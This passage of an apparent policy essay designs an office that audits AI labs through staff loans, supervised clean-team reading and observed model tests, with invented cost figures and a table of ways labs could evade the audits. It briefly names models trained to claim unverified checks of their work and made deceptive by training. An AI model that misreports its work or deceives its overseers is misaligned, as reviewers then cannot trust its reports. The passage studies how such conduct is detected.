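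Failed experiments are harder to deal with. Suppose the secondee reads that Lab C spent six months on a training method and gave it up. Back at Lab A, a colleague proposes the same method. If the secondee objects, they reveal Lab C's secret, but keeping quiet lets their employer waste six months. The agreement requires them to withdraw from the decision, although colleagues who know about the secondment may guess why.

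### Three levels of access

The Office asks for the least access that will answer its question.

| Level | Typical material | Who sees it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared findings | Verdicts, flaws that other labs need to fix, common test methods | All five labs, and outsiders once publication is safe | The Office's own system |
| Clean-team reading | Training and monitoring records, incident files, details of safeguards | Two permanent employees and one secondee | The owner's premises |
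| Observed tests | Model weights and unreleased models | The owner's staff run the test while the team watches | The owner's machines |

Companies already read one another's secrets in this way before a merger. Brundage and colleagues describe the "clean rooms" they use, which are isolated places or computer systems for studying sensitive information, and the clean teams that work in them. In the Office's version, a reading goes through five steps:

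1. The Office puts its question in writing, for example whether training rewarded a model for claiming to have checked its work.
2. The lab supplies an index of its records, and the team chooses which to open.
3. The team reads them on a monitored computer with no outside connection, which logs every file opened. Notes stay on that computer.
4. The lab can ask the team to remove a trade secret from the notes before they leave the building, but not a conclusion. An arbitrator settles any dispute within five days.
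5. The team reports its answer. It might write that training rewarded unverified claims, without giving the formula for the reward.

Each team includes only one secondee, so when that person explains a point by describing how their own lab works, the only other visitors listening are permanent staff of the Office. This limit protects the lender as well as the lab under review.

The agreement also has to cover AI tools. Avery Williams, a lawyer at McKool Smith, said that some companies now forbid potential buyers from running their confidential documents through AI. An outright ban would make the team very slow, given how heavily the three Hugging Face investigators relied on AI agents to get through their material. The Office may therefore install a model of its choice on the isolated computer, but the model's output can leave only through the checked notes.

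Observed tests protect the weights but let the lab see the questions. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that hide the questions from the lab. They report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, using hardware that hides each side's material from the other, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Until such hardware works for large models, the Office replaces each question after use. It can also plant unusual marker text in its tests, then check whether a later model has learned it.

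A lab may still refuse access. If it gives no adequate reason, the Office reports that it could not confirm the lab's safety claim, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its records.

### Ways round the agreement

| Clause | How a lab could evade it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of secondees | Nominate someone it can spare | The Office interviews nominees and rejects weak ones |
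| Pay and promotion | Give a returning secondee full pay and a dull project | The Office surveys former secondees and sends the results to the labs' boards |
| Shares | Leave the secondee out of a share sale and blame an oversight | The lab must let them sell later at the same price |
| Loyalty | Ask about a case casually over lunch | Secondees must report any such question |
| Recusal | Lobby for a convenient choice of "closest rival" | Outside board members choose and publish their reasons |
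| Cooling-off | Keep the secondee off a project on paper while its staff ask for advice | The Office can inspect the project's access records and messages |
| Reporting danger | Punish the secondee for some other breach of the rules | An arbitrator compares how the lab treated similar breaches |
| Ownership | Have the secondee save a good idea until the loan ends | Dated work notes show when the idea arose |
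| Memory | Use a secret and claim to have discovered it independently | The reading log can be compared with the lab's research notes |
| Clean-team reading | Leave an awkward training run out of the index | The Office compares the index with the computing time the lab used |
| Observed tests | Run a safer copy of the model | The Office later checks that the released model is the one it tested |

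Even under the rule that permanent staff lead every review, they can end up leading in name only. Brundage and colleagues note that a lead auditor could serve as a "front" for a subcontractor who does the real work. In the Office, an overstretched employee might sign whatever a brilliant secondee wrote. Requiring the leader's personal signature has improved results in financial auditing, and the Office could also make leaders defend their reasoning before colleagues.

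Some of the countermeasures are weak. OpenAI's dismissals in October show how hard it can be to tell whether someone is being punished for speaking to assessors or facing ordinary discipline. No clause can deal with a secondee who guesses what their employer would like and favors that outcome without being asked. The Office can only reduce such a person's influence over the verdict.

### The loan recalculated

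In the opening example, the lab refused a one-year loan because it would have lost money on it. The new terms shorten the loan to three months and cut the risk of a leak from 2% to 0.2%. The new figures are also invented, and are based on the assumption that the review is half as useful as a year's work would have been.

| | One-year loan | Three months with supervised reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $3M | $0.75M |
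| Delay to the lender's work | $20M | $5M |
| Expected loss from leaks | $10M | $1M |
| Total cost to the lender | $33M | $6.75M |
| Benefit to the lender | $20M | $10M |
| Lender's net result | −$13M | +$3.25M |
| Net result for all five firms | +$67M | +$43.25M |

The five labs together gain less from the short staff loan than they would from a one-year loan, but no lab would have agreed to lend staff for a year. Under the short loan, each lab gains more than it loses by lending staff, whatever the other four do, so the labs no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

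The new terms also change whom the lab chooses to lend. Under the old terms, the lab lost much less by lending someone it could spare. If the new terms reduce the costs and benefits of lending that person in the same proportions, the loan costs $0.85 million and brings in $1 million, a net gain of $0.15 million. The lab now does better by sending its best researcher.

The margin is thin, however. The table shows how far each assumption can move, with the others unchanged, before the lender loses money again.

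| Assumption | Value used | Lending fails if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness compared with a one-year loan | 50% | Below about 34% |
| Delay to the lender's work | $5M | Above $8.25M |
| Risk of a leak | 0.2% | Above 0.85% |
| Cost of a leak | $500M | Above about $2.1 billion |
| Cost of an industry shutdown to each firm | $4 billion | Below $2.7 billion |

Two smaller changes can together make the lab refuse, even if neither would alone. If the delay costs $7 million and the leak risk is 0.5%, the loan costs $10.25 million, which is more than the lab will accept.

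The least secure assumption is that a three-month loan is half as useful as a year-long one. If it were only a quarter as useful, in proportion to its length, the lender would gain $5 million but lose $1.75 million overall. For the assumption to hold, the secondee has to do the most valuable work early. That is plausible if they arrive with fresh knowledge and a hard case is waiting, but much less so if they spend the first month learning the Office's software. The assumption also cannot hold for one loan after another, since four secondees in a row would then do two years' worth of good in a single year. This is why the Office borrows from each lab once a year instead of keeping the desk filled.

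Protecting the other labs uses up most of the lender's remaining gain. A one-month cooling-off period costs the lender about $1.67 million if it delays work as much as a month's absence does. Having to compensate any lab whose secrets its secondee leaks would add an expected $1 million, at the same odds and cost as before. Together, these reduce the lender's gain to about $0.6 million, and a second month of cooling-off would turn it into a loss.

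### Secondees and the alternatives

The Office could try to manage without secondees altogether.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Leak risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondees | Current knowledge of training frontier models | Weakest, because they go back to a competitor | High without supervised reading | $6.75M to the lender per loan in the example |
| Permanent hires | Strong at first, then dated unless reviews refresh it | Strong if they have sold their shares | Low until a lab hires them | A full salary every year |
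| Retired experts | Good judgement, but ageing technical knowledge | Good if they hold no shares and will not return to a lab | Low | Fees for the days they work |
| Outside assessors | Strong on testing, weaker on training | Depends on who pays them and who controls access | Moderate, since one team may visit several labs | Roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit |

The last figure is a loose estimate by Brundage and colleagues, who put a more thorough audit at $1 million or more. At the top of the lower range, the cost of one short loan would pay for 11 basic audits. The comparison makes audits look somewhat cheaper than they are, because the auditors' fee does not include the time the lab's staff spend helping them, whereas most of a secondee's cost is disruption to the lender. Even so, the Office should not borrow a researcher for work an auditor can do, such as checking whether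 a lab followed its release policy. A secondee is worth the money when nobody at the Office can work out why a training run made a model deceptive.

Using outside assessors also avoids the competition-law questions that staff loans raise. Holland & Knight notes that Amodei compared such assessors to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

Someone who left a lab two months ago may know nearly as much as a secondee and has no employer to please. But such people are scarce, and many still hold shares they cannot sell. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving recent lab employees a narrow technical task within a larger audit when a long cooling-off period would otherwise rule them out. Experts who retired years ago would be more useful on the panel that hears appeals, where experience of past mistakes matters more than knowledge of the latest training methods.

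The Office would therefore rely on permanent staff to lead its reviews and on outside assessors for much of the testing. It would request secondees only in the few cases that need them. If Lab B refused to lend anyone, the Office could still review every lab's models, including B's, but it would have fewer people to consult when a result made no sense.
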